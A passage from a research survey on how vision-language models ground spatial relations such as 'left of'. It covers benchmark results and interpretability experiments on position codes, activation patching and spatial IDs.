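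The comparison of direction with containment or contact uses much larger samples. All five models did worse on direction, by 25 points for DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny, 14 for Grounding DINO and 12 for LLaVA. For Qwen2.5-VL the gap was 2.4 points, small enough to be chance. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because the containment group includes "with", and a model can find "the woman with the umbrella" by her appearance. No expression used facing as its only relation, so this test can't show how facing compares with the other relations.

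MGA-Net, which the researchers trained on CopsRef, receives the relative positions of candidate boxes as input. Direction ranked higher among its results than among the other models', and nearness ranked lower. Tumu and colleagues think that explicit box positions help with geometric relations, while models that process the whole image do better on vague ones. But Qwen2.5-VL beat MGA-Net on direction too, so the box positions gave MGA-Net no overall advantage.

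### Why one relation can help

A longer chain of steps should produce more errors, yet Qwen2.5-VL did better on expressions with one relation than on those with none. OWL-ViT, the detector that received only the object's name, helps to explain this:

| Relations in the expression | Expressions | OWL-ViT | Qwen2.5-VL | Grounding DINO | MGA-Net | LLaVA | DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
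| None | 1,202 | 67.8% | 66.1% | 73.9% | 62.4% | 42.9% | 41.1% |
| One | 3,787 | 60.5% | 71.4% | 73.9% | 64.9% | 40.3% | 42.5% |
| Two | 7,417 | 52.4% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 62.0% | 31.1% | 23.5% |
| Three | 180 | 55.0% | 62.8% | 67.8% | 65.2% | 30.2% | 11.1% |

OWL-ViT's input did not include the relations, so its drop from 67.8 to 60.5 percent must come from harder images or targets. Qwen2.5-VL improved by 5.3 points on those same harder examples.

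A relation in a request gives the model another step to get wrong, but also another clue to which object is meant. Suppose two mugs look equally red to a model, so it picks the right one half the time. If they stand on opposite sides of the laptop and the request adds "left of the laptop", a model that judges direction correctly 80 percent of the time will now pick the right mug 80 percent of the time. If colour had already settled the choice, the relation could only have added errors.

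Just naming the laptop might also help by directing the model to that part of the desk, so Qwen2.5-VL's gain doesn't prove that it identified the direction.

Tumu and colleagues also conclude that several relations are harder for general models than one. The raw scores fit this, but OWL-ViT's scores fell too. Qwen2.5-VL led OWL-ViT by 10.9 points with one relation and 12.6 with two, so harder pictures could account for its whole decline, and the same is true of Grounding DINO. Only DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny clearly fell further behind OWL-ViT, trailing it by 18 points with one relation, 29 with two and 44 with three. The comparison is rough, because harder pictures needn't affect every model equally and only 180 expressions had three relations.

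How two relations were combined made little difference to most models' scores. Qwen2.5-VL scored 65.8 percent when the relations were chained, 65.7 percent when the target had to satisfy both, and 63.2 percent when it had to satisfy only one. One chained description asked for the large branch to the right of a log behind a bear. Four models marked the log and Grounding DINO marked the bear, so they confused the target with a reference object rather than left with right.

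Duplicate objects had a clearer effect. In 4,730 cases, the image contained more than one example of at least one object named in the expression. Accuracy was 5.7 points lower on these cases than on the rest, averaged over the five models and OWL-ViT. OWL-ViT's accuracy fell the most, by 8.4 points. The other five models fell by 5.2 points on average, from 3.6 for Grounding DINO to 7.3 for LLaVA.

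That drop is small compared with the difficulties on InstanceBench, where every image has at least four objects of the target's kind. In CopsRef, the duplicate may be a second laptop rather than a second mug, and a single extra object puts an image in the harder group.

### Relative position in cluttered scenes

Wasi and colleagues' benchmark, SpatiaLab, has 1,400 questions about images that contain 21.5 objects on average, and 212 of the questions concern relative position. Each question has a version with four options and a version that the model must answer in its own words, with another model marking the answer.

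| | Relative position, four options | Relative position, own words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.5% | 69.8% |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 66.0% | 31.6% |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.7% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.1% | 10.9% |

Answer options help because the model only has to recognise a correct relation. People also scored more than 20 points lower without them, so part of the drop must come from the questions or the marking. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra's high score on RefSpatial suggests that the best current models would do considerably better.

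Nearness looks much harder here than on CopsRef. GPT-5-mini answered 58.1 percent of the open questions about directional relations correctly but did far worse on "proximity gradients", and a large open model scored 9.3 percent on the latter. The name suggests that the model has to compare several distances, whereas a description such as "the chair near the monitor" may need only a rough association between two objects. The groups of questions are small, some with as few as 25.

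Extra training in spatial reasoning did little to improve scores on relative position. SpaceThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B specialised for spatial reasoning, scored 38.2 percent on questions with four options, slightly below the general model's 40.1 percent. Wasi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 40 percent of their own questions. Its score on the remaining relative-position questions rose from 26.2 to 27.8 percent, while its score on questions about size and scale rose by 17 points. The starting score of 26.2 percent is far below the 40.1 percent in the main test, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way.

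Reasoning had mixed effects. Wasi and colleagues report a 13-point gain on relative position for models that reason before answering. But in their main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same with thinking as without it, and the thinking version of Gemini 2 Flash scored 12 points lower than the ordinary one.

### Wrong pairs, reversed directions and conspicuous objects

*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 skills that a robot might need. GPT-4o pointed to the right place for 40.6 percent of ordinary objects but only 27.1 percent of those identified by a spatial relation. People scored 95.5 and 92.0 percent. These figures don't show how GPT-4o got the relations wrong, but the paper also examined the model's failures one skill at a time.

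In the pointing task, the researchers found two typical mistakes with relations. Sometimes GPT-4o reasoned about a pair of objects that didn't stand in the described relation at all. At other times it had the direction wrong. For boxes, they classified the cases in which the prediction didn't overlap the target at all:

| Cause of a complete miss, relational descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Described the target correctly but put the box elsewhere | 54% |
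| Found the relevant objects but misjudged their relation | 30% |
| Recognised the wrong kind of object | 8% |
| Right kind of object, wrong idea of where it was | 8% |

On InstanceBench, by contrast, more than half of the failures with one reference object were confirmed switches to another object of the same kind as the target. The two results are compatible because GPT-4o was poor at writing coordinates and the *BEAR* images weren't chosen to include look-alikes. Qi and colleagues also judged the cause from GPT-4o's written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect how it reached its answer.

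Reversed directions were most visible in questions about moving through a room. GPT-4o was given frames from a video and had to fill in the turns on a route from a bed to a window. The correct turns were left and then right, but it answered right and then left. Such direction errors made up 46 percent of its failures in planning a path and 45 percent of its failures in judging where an object was relative to the viewer. With step-by-step reasoning, it answered 34.3 percent of the questions about position relative to the viewer correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing and 88.5 percent for people. Qi and colleagues attribute these errors to an unstable frame of reference, meaning that the model doesn't consistently use the same viewpoint to tell left from right. In a still picture, a reversal could have other internal causes, which *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*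 (2026) investigates by altering position codes.

Wasi and colleagues describe a different pattern, in which models drift towards whatever stands out. Asked for the leftmost of three red cubes, a model may choose the middle one because it is brighter or more central. In their account, a model can start its reasoning with the correct cube and end with a more conspicuous one. They propose that the network blends the features of neighbouring objects until similar cubes are hard to tell apart.

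That cause is a hypothesis that the researchers didn't test. They give examples of the drift but don't count how often it occurs. In the experiments on Go boards and coloured shapes, encoders kept objects separate in simple images, so blending is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A more direct test would be to brighten one of the wrong cubes, leave everything else alone, and count how many answers moved to it.

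Two attempts to fix these failures suggest that better position information helps. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5 tools that detect objects, estimate depth and record how objects are arranged, which raised its overall score on *BEAR* by 9.1 points. Wasi and colleagues had several copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash describe the image, list the objects and write down their relations, one step after another. On 25 questions about relative position, the score stayed at 60 percent when the model was given answer options and fell from 50 to 36 percent when it wasn't. The copies worked from a description written by the same model, so an early mistake about position would have carried through every later step.

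### Whose left?

Some apparent errors are valid answers to an ambiguous request. Suppose a chair faces the camera and has a cup on each side. "The cup to the left of the chair" could mean the cup on the left of the picture, or the cup on the right of the picture, which is to the left of someone sitting in the chair.

Linguists call each such system of directions a frame of reference. A relative frame uses a viewer's standpoint, which in a photograph is usually the camera's. An intrinsic frame uses the reference object's own front and sides, and an absolute frame uses fixed directions such as north. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) illustrates the difference between the first two with a ball that is behind a car from the camera's viewpoint but to the car's own right. A bowl doesn't create this ambiguity because it has no front, and so no left or right side of its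 own. If the chair faced away from the camera, the relative and intrinsic frames would pick the same cup.

The 2024 paper marks the camera's view as the preferred reading. This frame is easier for a model to use because left and right follow directly from positions in the image, while the chair's frame also requires working out which way the chair faces. Many tests also reward using the camera's frame. Kamath and colleagues, for example, define left and right from the viewer's side throughout What'sUp, so a model that could use only that frame would not be penalised.

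To separate a true error from an ambiguous question, a tester has to name the frame. With the chair facing the camera, the same two cups then give different information:

| Request | Model picks the cup on the picture's left | Model picks the cup on the picture's right |
|---|---|---|
| "The cup to the left of the chair" | Valid, using the camera's view | Valid, using the chair's view |
| "The cup to the left of the chair, as the camera sees it" | Correct | Error, perhaps a reversed direction |
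| "The cup on the chair's own left" | Error, perhaps a default to the camera's view | Correct |

Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, removed the ambiguity in this way for words whose meaning depends on the speaker. Their pictures show a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four objects. The prompt names the speaker and the person whose preference the speaker expresses, and a green square marks the target. The model chooses among four messages, which combine "I prefer" or "you prefer" with "mine" or "yours" in one task and with "this one" or "that one" in another.

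Most of the seven models were close to people at naming the objects. On the "mine" and "yours" items, the best model chose the right message 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for people. On the "this one" and "that one" items, it scored 70.2 percent and people scored 83 percent, while several of the other models were near chance. Ambiguity about the frame of reference can't explain these gaps, because the prompt named the speaker, and both the picture and the prompt showed which objects were near them.

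The task is the reverse of visual grounding, since the model chooses words for a marked object, and it tests distance from a speaker rather than left and right. It still shows that models can fail to use another person's standpoint even when the prompt specifies it. Instructions to consider the speaker, the owner and the distances step by step brought models close to human performance on "mine" and "yours". On "this one" and "that one", models remained far behind people, and most of their improvement came from choosing correctly between "I" and "you".

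## Where a model's sense of left and right comes from

A request such as "the mug left of the laptop, as the camera sees it" settles whose left the user means, but the model still needs an internal signal that distinguishes left from right. It could get one from three sources:

- the content of the patches, since printed text or a mug's handle looks different in a mirror
- the vision encoder's position code, which marks each patch's row and column
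- the order in which the visual tokens enter the language model, together with the position numbers they receive there

The source of a model's sense of left and right affects which repairs are worth trying. If the encoder already supplies a good direction signal, a new position code won't fix the remaining errors.

### Two kinds of position code

Without a position code, an encoder would process a patch nearly the same way wherever it was in the image. InternVL3 has a learned position vector for each cell of a 32 by 32 grid, and adds the matching vector to each patch before the first layer.

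Qwen2.5-VL uses a rotary code instead. In each attention layer, the encoder compares a "query" vector $q$ from one patch with a "key" vector $k$ from another. The rotary code first turns each vector by an angle proportional to its patch's column number, $w_q$ or $w_k$. If $R_a$ is a rotation by angle $a$ and $\theta$ is the angle per column, then

$$(R_{\theta w_q}\,q)\cdot(R_{\theta w_k}\,k) = q\cdot R_{\theta(w_k-w_q)}\,k$$

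The comparison between two patches depends on how many columns apart they are and in which direction, but not on where the pair lies in the image. Rows work the same way. Qwen3-VL uses both a learned table and a rotary code.

Models need this code to answer left-right questions. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (November 2026) removed the column information from the encoders of two Qwen2.5-VL models and InternVL3-2B. The models' accuracy on two-option left-right questions fell to between 48 and 50 percent, no better than guessing, while their accuracy on up-down questions changed by at most 5.6 points. But removing the code can't show whether it determines which answer a model gives.

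### The mirror experiment

To test that, the researchers reversed the code instead of removing it:

1. They asked a question about the original image, such as whether the mug is to the left or right of the laptop.
2. They flipped the image horizontally and asked again. A real flip changes all three possible sources of direction at once.
3. They went back to the original pixels but gave each patch the column number of its mirror position, only inside the vision encoder.
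4. They checked whether the answer from step 3 matched the one from step 2.

If the grid has $W$ columns, numbered from 0, the new column number is

$$w' = W - 1 - w$$

The desk photograph has 80 columns, and the target mug occupies columns 28 to 31. When the column numbers are mirrored and the pixels stay in place, the mug's patches are renumbered 48 to 51. If the laptop occupies columns 40 to 63, its patches are renumbered 16 to 39. The code now places the mug to the right of the laptop.

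The researchers used 383 left-right questions from CV-Bench, a test based on photographs. The last two columns show how often the model's answer matched the one it gave for the flipped image:

| Model | Position code | Accuracy on original images | Match, normal code | Match, mirrored code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rotary | 90.1% | 8.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Both | 93.2% | 6.3% | 89.6% |
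| InternVL3-2B | Learned table | 72.1% | 19.8% | 84.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | Learned table | 93.2% | 8.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Rotary | 73.1% | 46.0% | 87.5% |

The main result is the 84.3 to 93.2 percent range in the first three models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is harder to interpret because it answers "left" to 71 percent of the questions, whatever the image shows. When the mirrored code disrupted the model, its answers partly reverted to this bias toward "left".

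The reverse test shows that patch content matters less. The researchers flipped the pixels but restored the original column numbers, so the objects looked mirrored while the code still gave their old positions. In the three main models, 76 to 91 percent of answers then differed from those for the ordinary flipped image.

The language model's own position information had little effect on the answers. Mirroring the visual tokens' column numbers in the language model changed at most 2.5 percent of the answers that were correct for both the original and the flipped image. This is a weak test for Qwen2.5-VL, whose language model encodes columns so faintly that mirroring changes no rotation angle by more than 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3-2B, mirroring changed the angles by 0.32 radians on average, yet almost all the answers stayed the same. Reversing the order of the tokens in each row changed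 0.3 to 2.9 percent of answers in the three model series.

The mirrored code also changed the boxes models drew. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 131 RefCOCO descriptions containing "left" or "right". Each image had another object of the same kind as the target on the opposite side. With the mirrored code, the model's box matched the one it drew for the flipped image 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent with the normal code. The code therefore affected both which object the model chose and where it placed the box. But about a third of the boxes fitted none of the patterns the researchers looked for.

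Part of the main result follows from the encoder's design. An encoder treats patches almost identically except for their position codes, so mirroring the codes is nearly the same as moving every patch to the other side of the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only four of the encoder's 32 layers let every patch attend to every other. Mirroring the codes in those four layers flipped as many answers as mirroring them in all 32. The last layer alone accounted for about three quarters of the effect, which the design doesn't explain.

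### Direction or disruption

A question with two options can exaggerate this kind of result. If a strange position code merely confuses the model, any answer that changes will change to the opposite relation, which looks like a response to the mirror. The researchers therefore also rearranged the columns in ways that weren't mirrors. They counted how many left-right answers changed among those that had been correct for both the original and the flipped image.

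Shifting the columns by half the image's width changed 78 to 84 percent of these answers, compared with 83 to 95 percent for the mirror. The shift swaps the two halves of the image, so it often reverses the order of two objects also, but this can't fully explain its effect. In InternVL3-2B, the shift changed 97 percent of answers when it left the objects in the same order and 83 percent when it reversed them.

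Random rearrangements provide a clearer comparison, because some happen to reverse the order of the two objects and others don't. For questions where the researchers could locate both objects, these shares of answers changed:

| Model | Random, order kept | Random, order reversed | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2% | 62.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.1% | 61.0% | 83.8% |
| InternVL3-2B | 43.5% | 69.6% | 87.1% |
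| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.6% | 44.6% | 93.6% |

Some answers changed even when the order stayed the same, which suggests disruption. Reversing the order changed another 19 to 31 percent of answers, so direction seems to matter too. Counting questions provide separate evidence of disruption, because mirroring the code lowered the two Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy on them by 16 and 18 points, while flipping the image left it unchanged.

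What'sUp offers "left", "right", "on" and "under" as answers, so a reversal can be told apart from a random error. The mirror reversed 72 to 95 percent of left-right answers. When random rearrangements changed an answer in the Qwen models, the new answer was the opposite direction only 3 to 39 percent of the time, and most of these shares were below the 33 percent expected from a random choice among the three other options. The half-width shift behaved more like the mirror, so an orderly change to the code tends to produce an orderly change in the answer. InternVL3-2B is an exception, because even random rearrangements often reversed its answers.

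In these models, changing the encoder's code is enough to change most left-right answers, usually to the opposite side. But this doesn't prove that a model compares the positions of two objects, because when the mirror reverses their order, it usually also moves the object in question to the other half of the image. A model that treated "left of the laptop" as "on the left of the picture" could produce much the same results.

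Models' answers about vertical relations depend less clearly on the code. Mirroring the rows changed 78 to 84 percent of up-down answers on What'sUp and 46 to 70 percent on CV-Bench, where a rate near 50 percent could come from guessing between two options. Image content may help more with vertical relations, since a mug on a table and a mug under it differ in visible contact as well as height.

### The errors that remain

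The models still get some left-right questions wrong, even though their encoders supply a signal that controls most answers. To examine these errors, the researchers swapped the two objects in each question, which should reverse the answer. The two Qwen2.5-VL models and InternVL3-2B gave the same relation both times in 64 to 93 percent of their errors on left-right and up-down questions.

Several faults would produce this pattern:

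- The model may find the relation but attach it to the wrong object.
- It may fail to locate one of the objects.
- It may ignore the reference object and answer from the target's place in the picture. If both objects are in the left half, it would answer "left" for each.
- It may simply favour one word.

Giving a model a blank image tests whether it favors "left" or "right" regardless of what the image shows. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 93 percent of wrong left-right answers matched the model's answer for a blank image, compared with 63 percent of correct ones. The gap was smaller in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 66 and 50 percent, and InternVL3-2B showed no such gap. A preference for one word therefore explains only some of the errors, and only in some models.

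One experiment with a retrained model also points to the language model. SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that its developers trained for spatial reasoning. Combining its language model with the original vision encoder kept the whole improvement in accuracy, while combining its vision encoder with the original language model scored 4.1 points below the original model. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two parts may fit together poorly after separate training, but it is consistent with SpatialLadder having learned to make better use of much the same visual signal.

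### First a place, then a colour

Other studies trace what happens to position information after it leaves the encoder. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with activation patching on rows of three objects. Suppose the squares in an image are red, green and blue from left to right. The model should complete "The color of the square to the left of the green square is" with "red".

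A second run uses other colours and asks for the square on the right, which is black. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer depended on the layer:

| Layer where the vector was copied | Answer in the first run | What the copied vector supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | Red | Nothing that changed the answer |
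| 20 to 22 | Blue | "Third place", without a colour |
| 23 to 27 | Black | The colour itself |

Blue was the colour in third place in the first image, but it wasn't the correct answer to either question, so the model must have represented the place separately and used it to look up a colour. All five models in the study went through the same three phases, though at different layers.

Assouel and colleagues had found a similar sequence in the same model in 2025, using the caption task described earlier. Between layers 5 and 15, the model added each object's location to the representations of the words for that object already in the caption. Attention heads mainly in layers 18 to 21 then computed which location the caption hadn't covered, and heads in layers 21 to 27 retrieved the features of the object there.

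These locations act as an index, much like numbers on lockers, because they don't depend on what is stored in them. Assouel and colleagues showed this with the vectors that attention uses to find image patches, known as keys. They averaged the difference between the keys at locations A and B over many images, so that the features of particular objects largely cancelled out:

$$D = \text{average of }(K_B - K_A)$$

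They then changed the keys in a new image:

$$K_A' = K_A + D \qquad\qquad K_B' = K_B - D$$

In the layers that retrieve features, this swap was 93 to 99 percent effective at making the model report B's colour when asked about A. It was much less effective in earlier layers.

### Order information in the background

Assouel and colleagues didn't establish where the index comes from. To find out, *Dual Mechanisms* trained a classifier to label the visual tokens covering the three objects as left, middle or right, then applied it to the empty background. The classifier gave the tokens above and below each object the same label as the object, so the information formed vertical strips across the image.

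The models use these strips. When the researchers swapped only the tokens of the left and right squares, the answers didn't change reliably. When they swapped the whole strips, including the background, Qwen2-VL-7B named the colour on the opposite side. A method that keeps only the tokens covering the mugs and the laptop could therefore discard some of the information about where those objects are.

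The type of position code affects when the strips appear. Gemma 3 adds a learned position vector to each patch at the start, and its strips were present before the first attention layer. Qwen2-VL uses a rotary code, which acts only through attention. A classifier on its patches did no better than guessing at first, and the strips formed over the next five to ten layers.

The language model can also work out an order for itself. To test this, the researchers replaced each square's token vectors with those of a square of the same colour that had appeared alone in the middle of an image, and replaced the background with that of an empty image. This kept the colours but removed the encoder's order information. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100 to 60 percent, still well above the 33 percent expected from guessing. Exchanging the squares' tokens alone now changed the answer, but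 only in layers 11 to 20, so the language model had built its own order signal there.

The mirror experiment showed slight signs of a similar backup. After the researchers removed the encoder's column code, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still gave answers that matched the image on 47 and 44 questions, respectively. Mirroring both the token order and the position numbers in the language model changed about 30 percent of those answers.

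Pixtral-12B doesn't fit the general pattern. Exchanging strips had an effect only in layers 8 to 17 of its language model, which seems to build the order itself. Pixtral-12B was also much less accurate, scoring 55 percent on the squares, while the other four models scored at least 98 percent.

### Strengthening the signal

If weak order information causes errors, strengthening it should correct some of them. The researchers tested this on photographs, with questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They took the directions that their classifiers had learned and added them to every visual token:

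$$e_t' = e_t + \alpha\,p$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector of token $t$, $p$ is a learned direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength, from 1 to 15. The method doesn't require the objects' locations or the relation in the question. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it with the two options in both orders, so guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Accuracy before | Failures corrected, best strength for each item | Failures corrected, one strength for all | Failures corrected, random directions |
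|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60.0% | 54.5% | 42.6% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.7% | 40.2% | 26.8% | 9.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 90.0% | 54.5% | 27.3% | 2.3% |

The top figure of 55 percent is an upper limit, because choosing the best strength for each item requires knowing the correct answer. A more realistic test used some of the failures to choose a single strength, then applied it to the rest. Across the two smaller models, this corrected 33 of 114 failures, while random directions corrected 16. For Gemma on left-right questions, the difference was small, with nine corrections against seven for random directions.

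The method also adds the same vector to every token, so it doesn't directly increase the difference between tokens on the left and those on the right. Any benefit has to arise in later processing. This makes the corrections weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism than the patching results are.

Even so, the directions the classifier learned seem to generalize beyond left and right. Those learned from left-right examples corrected 33 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's up-down failures, compared with 35 percent for those learned from up-down examples. Part of the signal may therefore represent "first" or "second" along a line, rather than "left" or "above". On seven tests of other visual skills, the method lowered scores by at most 5 points.

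### Spatial IDs in the words of the question

The language model may also store an object's location in the word that names it. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, ran the same question on an image and its mirror image, then copied internal values from one run to the other. Copying the values for the visual tokens changed the answer in early layers, and copying those for all the words changed it in later layers. Copying only the values for the words naming the two objects, such as "dog" and "cat", had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers.

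They concluded that the model writes each object's location into its name, and they call this added component a spatial ID. To isolate it, they placed pictures of objects in the 16 cells of a 4 by 4 grid. Let $\phi(o,p)$ be the vector for the word "mug", or any other object $o$, when that object is in cell $p$. Subtracting the average over all the cells removes whatever stays the same when the object moves, such as the meaning of the word:

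$$\Delta_o(p) = \phi(o,p) - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{p'}\phi(o,p')$$

Averaging the result over $N$ different objects gives the general spatial ID for that cell:

$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\Delta_o(p)$$

A simplified model of attention suggests where these IDs come from. Suppose attention copies information from the mug's patch into the word "mug", and that the patch contains a content part and a position code $\psi(p)$. The word's vector is then roughly

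$$\phi(o,p) \approx c_o + M\psi(p)$$

where $c_o$ depends only on the object and $M$ is a fixed matrix. Subtracting the average cancels $c_o$ and leaves

$$\Delta(p) \approx M\left(\psi(p) - \bar\psi\right)$$

where $\bar\psi$ is the average position code. In this account, a spatial ID is the image's position code translated into the language model's own vectors. A simple linear fit from position codes to spatial IDs explained about 85 percent of the variation or more.

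To test whether models use the IDs, Kang and colleagues added the ID for one side of the image to an object's name and subtracted the ID for the other side. This reversed a median of about 64 percent of answers across 11 models when the IDs were chosen to oppose the original answer. Random vectors of the same size reversed 29.5 percent. The IDs clearly influence answers, but the random vectors' effect shows that changes of this size also disrupt the models.

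Spatial IDs can also help locate the source of an error. When LLaVA-1.5 7B and Llama 3.2 11B answered wrongly, their spatial IDs tended to be wrong too, so the later steps had often worked correctly from wrong locations. Blurring parts of the image suggested that LLaVA often failed to detect the object, whereas Llama more likely lost the location while passing it from the image to the words. These errors differ from the Qwen and InternVL errors described above, many of which could also be explained by a failure to attach the relation to the right object.

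Kang and colleagues also used the IDs as a training signal. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on artificial images, with an extra penalty for incorrect IDs. Its accuracy on photographs rose from 77 to 91 percent. Without the penalty, the same number of training steps raised it to 85 percent.

A flat grid doesn't represent depth, and some models seem to use height instead. In LLaVA, changing an object's vertical ID also changed whether the model placed it in front of or behind something. In the mirror experiment, reversing the row numbers changed 44 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about which object was farther away, while reversing the column numbers changed 20 percent. Objects higher in a photograph are often farther away, so height is a useful cue, but it fails for a lamp hanging close to the camera.

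### Reading the relation through the words

The two accounts seem to conflict. In *Dual Mechanisms*, the final token can get the information it needs from the image, but according to Kang and colleagues, the words of the question hold the location. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that the route the information takes depends on the task.

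They gave Qwen3-VL-4B conflicting information. The model processed one image, but the researchers replaced the vectors of the question's words, at every layer, with those from a run on a different image. For photographs of two objects, the second image was a mirror image of the first. The answer then showed which source the model relied on:

| Task | Followed the words, simple shapes | Followed the words, photographs |
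|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| State the relation between two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| State where one object is in the image | 0.0% | 89.9% |

For relations, the model first transfers the visual information to the question's words, and the final token then gets it from those words. To name an object, the final token gets the information directly from the image. For the third task, the model uses either route. Salazar and colleagues think that a cluttered photograph may force the model to find the object before stating its position.

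This would explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Kang and colleagues asked for a relation, as in "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" In the experiments with coloured squares, the answer was a colour, so Salazar and colleagues class them as recognition, even though the model had to use a relation to choose the square.

The study also shows how removing part of a model can mislead researchers. The model normally names objects by letting the final token attend to the image. When the researchers blocked that attention, the model was just as accurate because the information reached the final token through the words instead. Such an experiment can show what a model is able to do without showing what it usually does. The same caution applies to the language model's backup order signal, which was clearest after researchers had removed the encoder's information.

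### Where the accounts agree and differ

| Work | Typical question | Where the signal lies | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* | Is the cup left or right of the plate? | The encoder's position code | 8 billion parameters |
| *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* | What colour is the square left of the green one? | Visual tokens, including the background | 12 billion |
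| Assouel and colleagues | Which object is missing from the caption? | Location indices that retrieve features | 7 billion |
| Kang and colleagues | Is the dog left or right of the cat? | The words that name the objects | 14 billion |
| Salazar and colleagues | Where is the dog in relation to the cat? | The question's words, for relations | 32 billion |

Most of these findings can describe different stages of one process, in which the encoder's position code shapes the visual tokens, the language model transfers locations to the relevant words or to the final token, and later layers turn those locations into an answer. Song and colleagues' patching results, described at the start, showed the same order, from visual tokens to words to the final token. But no study has followed a signal through the whole process in one model.

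The two accounts conflict over the role of the background. The simplified derivation of spatial IDs assumes that a word gets its location from the patch containing the object. In *Dual Mechanisms*, swapping the objects' tokens but not the surrounding strips usually didn't change the answer. Either words also get information from the strips, or models use different routes for the two kinds of question.

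Visual grounding may not follow either route exactly. To find "the mug left of the laptop", the model has to use a relation to choose an object, as it does with the coloured squares, and then return coordinates instead of a colour. Of these studies, only the mirror experiment examined boxes, and only as a secondary test.

### Why the largest models may differ

The best evidence that these mechanisms persist in larger models comes from Salazar and colleagues. In photographs, answers about relations followed the words 91 percent of the time in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 99 percent of the time in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions. However, all three models belong to one family, and a model with a different design, such as Pixtral, can produce direction in another way.

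Larger models also make few of the errors that these experiments correct. Qwen3-VL-8B failed only 6 of the 440 photograph questions, while the smaller models failed more than 170. Strengthening the order signal corrected four of the six, but that is too few cases to show that weak order information is still an important cause of failure. The errors that remain in strong models, such as choosing the wrong person in a crowd, may have other causes.

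Outside researchers can't test this in the leading commercial models, because patching requires access to internal values. Most of these experiments also examined a single predicted word, whereas the commercial models can write out their reasoning before they answer. A model can write that the mug is on the left and use that text later, which gives it another way to carry spatial information.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help. It raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on the photograph questions from 60.0 to 75.2 percent but lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 52.7 to 46.4 percent. Gemma's reasoning often placed both objects correctly, but its final answer then gave the relation for the wrong object.

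## When only the wording says which object is meant

Suppose the desk now holds one mug and one laptop. A model has found both, and its visual tokens carry a reliable left-right signal. It still has to identify the target, the reference object and the direction of the relation from the request.

Let the mug's centre be at pixel 1,500 from the left edge and the laptop's at pixel 2,600. If $x_T$ is the target's position and $x_R$ the reference object's, the target is on the left when $x_T - x_R$ is negative. Swapping the names changes the sign, although nothing in the picture has moved:

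| Request | Target | Reference object | $x_T - x_R$ | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mug left of the laptop | Mug | Laptop | −1,100 | The mug |
| The laptop right of the mug | Laptop | Mug | +1,100 | The laptop |
| The laptop left of the mug | Laptop | Mug | +1,100 | Nothing matches |

The first and third requests contain the same words, so a model that ignored word order would return the mug for both. A model could also identify the relation correctly but return the wrong one of its two objects, as four models did when they marked the log instead of the branch beside it. Matching each object to its role in the relation is called role binding.

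### Word order and blank images

Early image-text models were poor at this, a weakness made widely known by two benchmarks, Winoground (2022) and ARO (2023). *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) describes Winoground as pairing captions that use the same words but reverse the relation, and ARO as testing sensitivity to relations and word order. The paper that introduced ARO compared the models to "bags of words". Matching captions with pictures rarely required attention to word order, just as it rarely required knowing which mug was red. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the best current models almost always pass simple tests of this kind.

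Another old concern is that a model might answer from the words alone. The blank-image test described earlier can reveal a model's default answer. If the model gives the same answer to a real image, that proves little by itself, because a default of "left" is correct on half of a balanced test. It is more useful to compare how often the default matches the model's wrong answers with how often it matches its right ones, and the mirror experiment reported both.

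Asking the question both ways round is a stricter check, because a model that gives the same default answer each time can't be right both times. Combining a model's answers to the original and swapped questions cancels out preferences that don't depend on the roles. According to *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, this may be why some methods that combine the answers improve spatial scores.

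### The same scene as a picture and as text

Song and colleagues asked such pairs of questions about scenes. They gave a multimodal model either an image or a written description of the same layout with a blank white image. They also gave the description to the text-only language model that the multimodal model was built from. If a model fails with the written description, poor visual perception can't be the reason.

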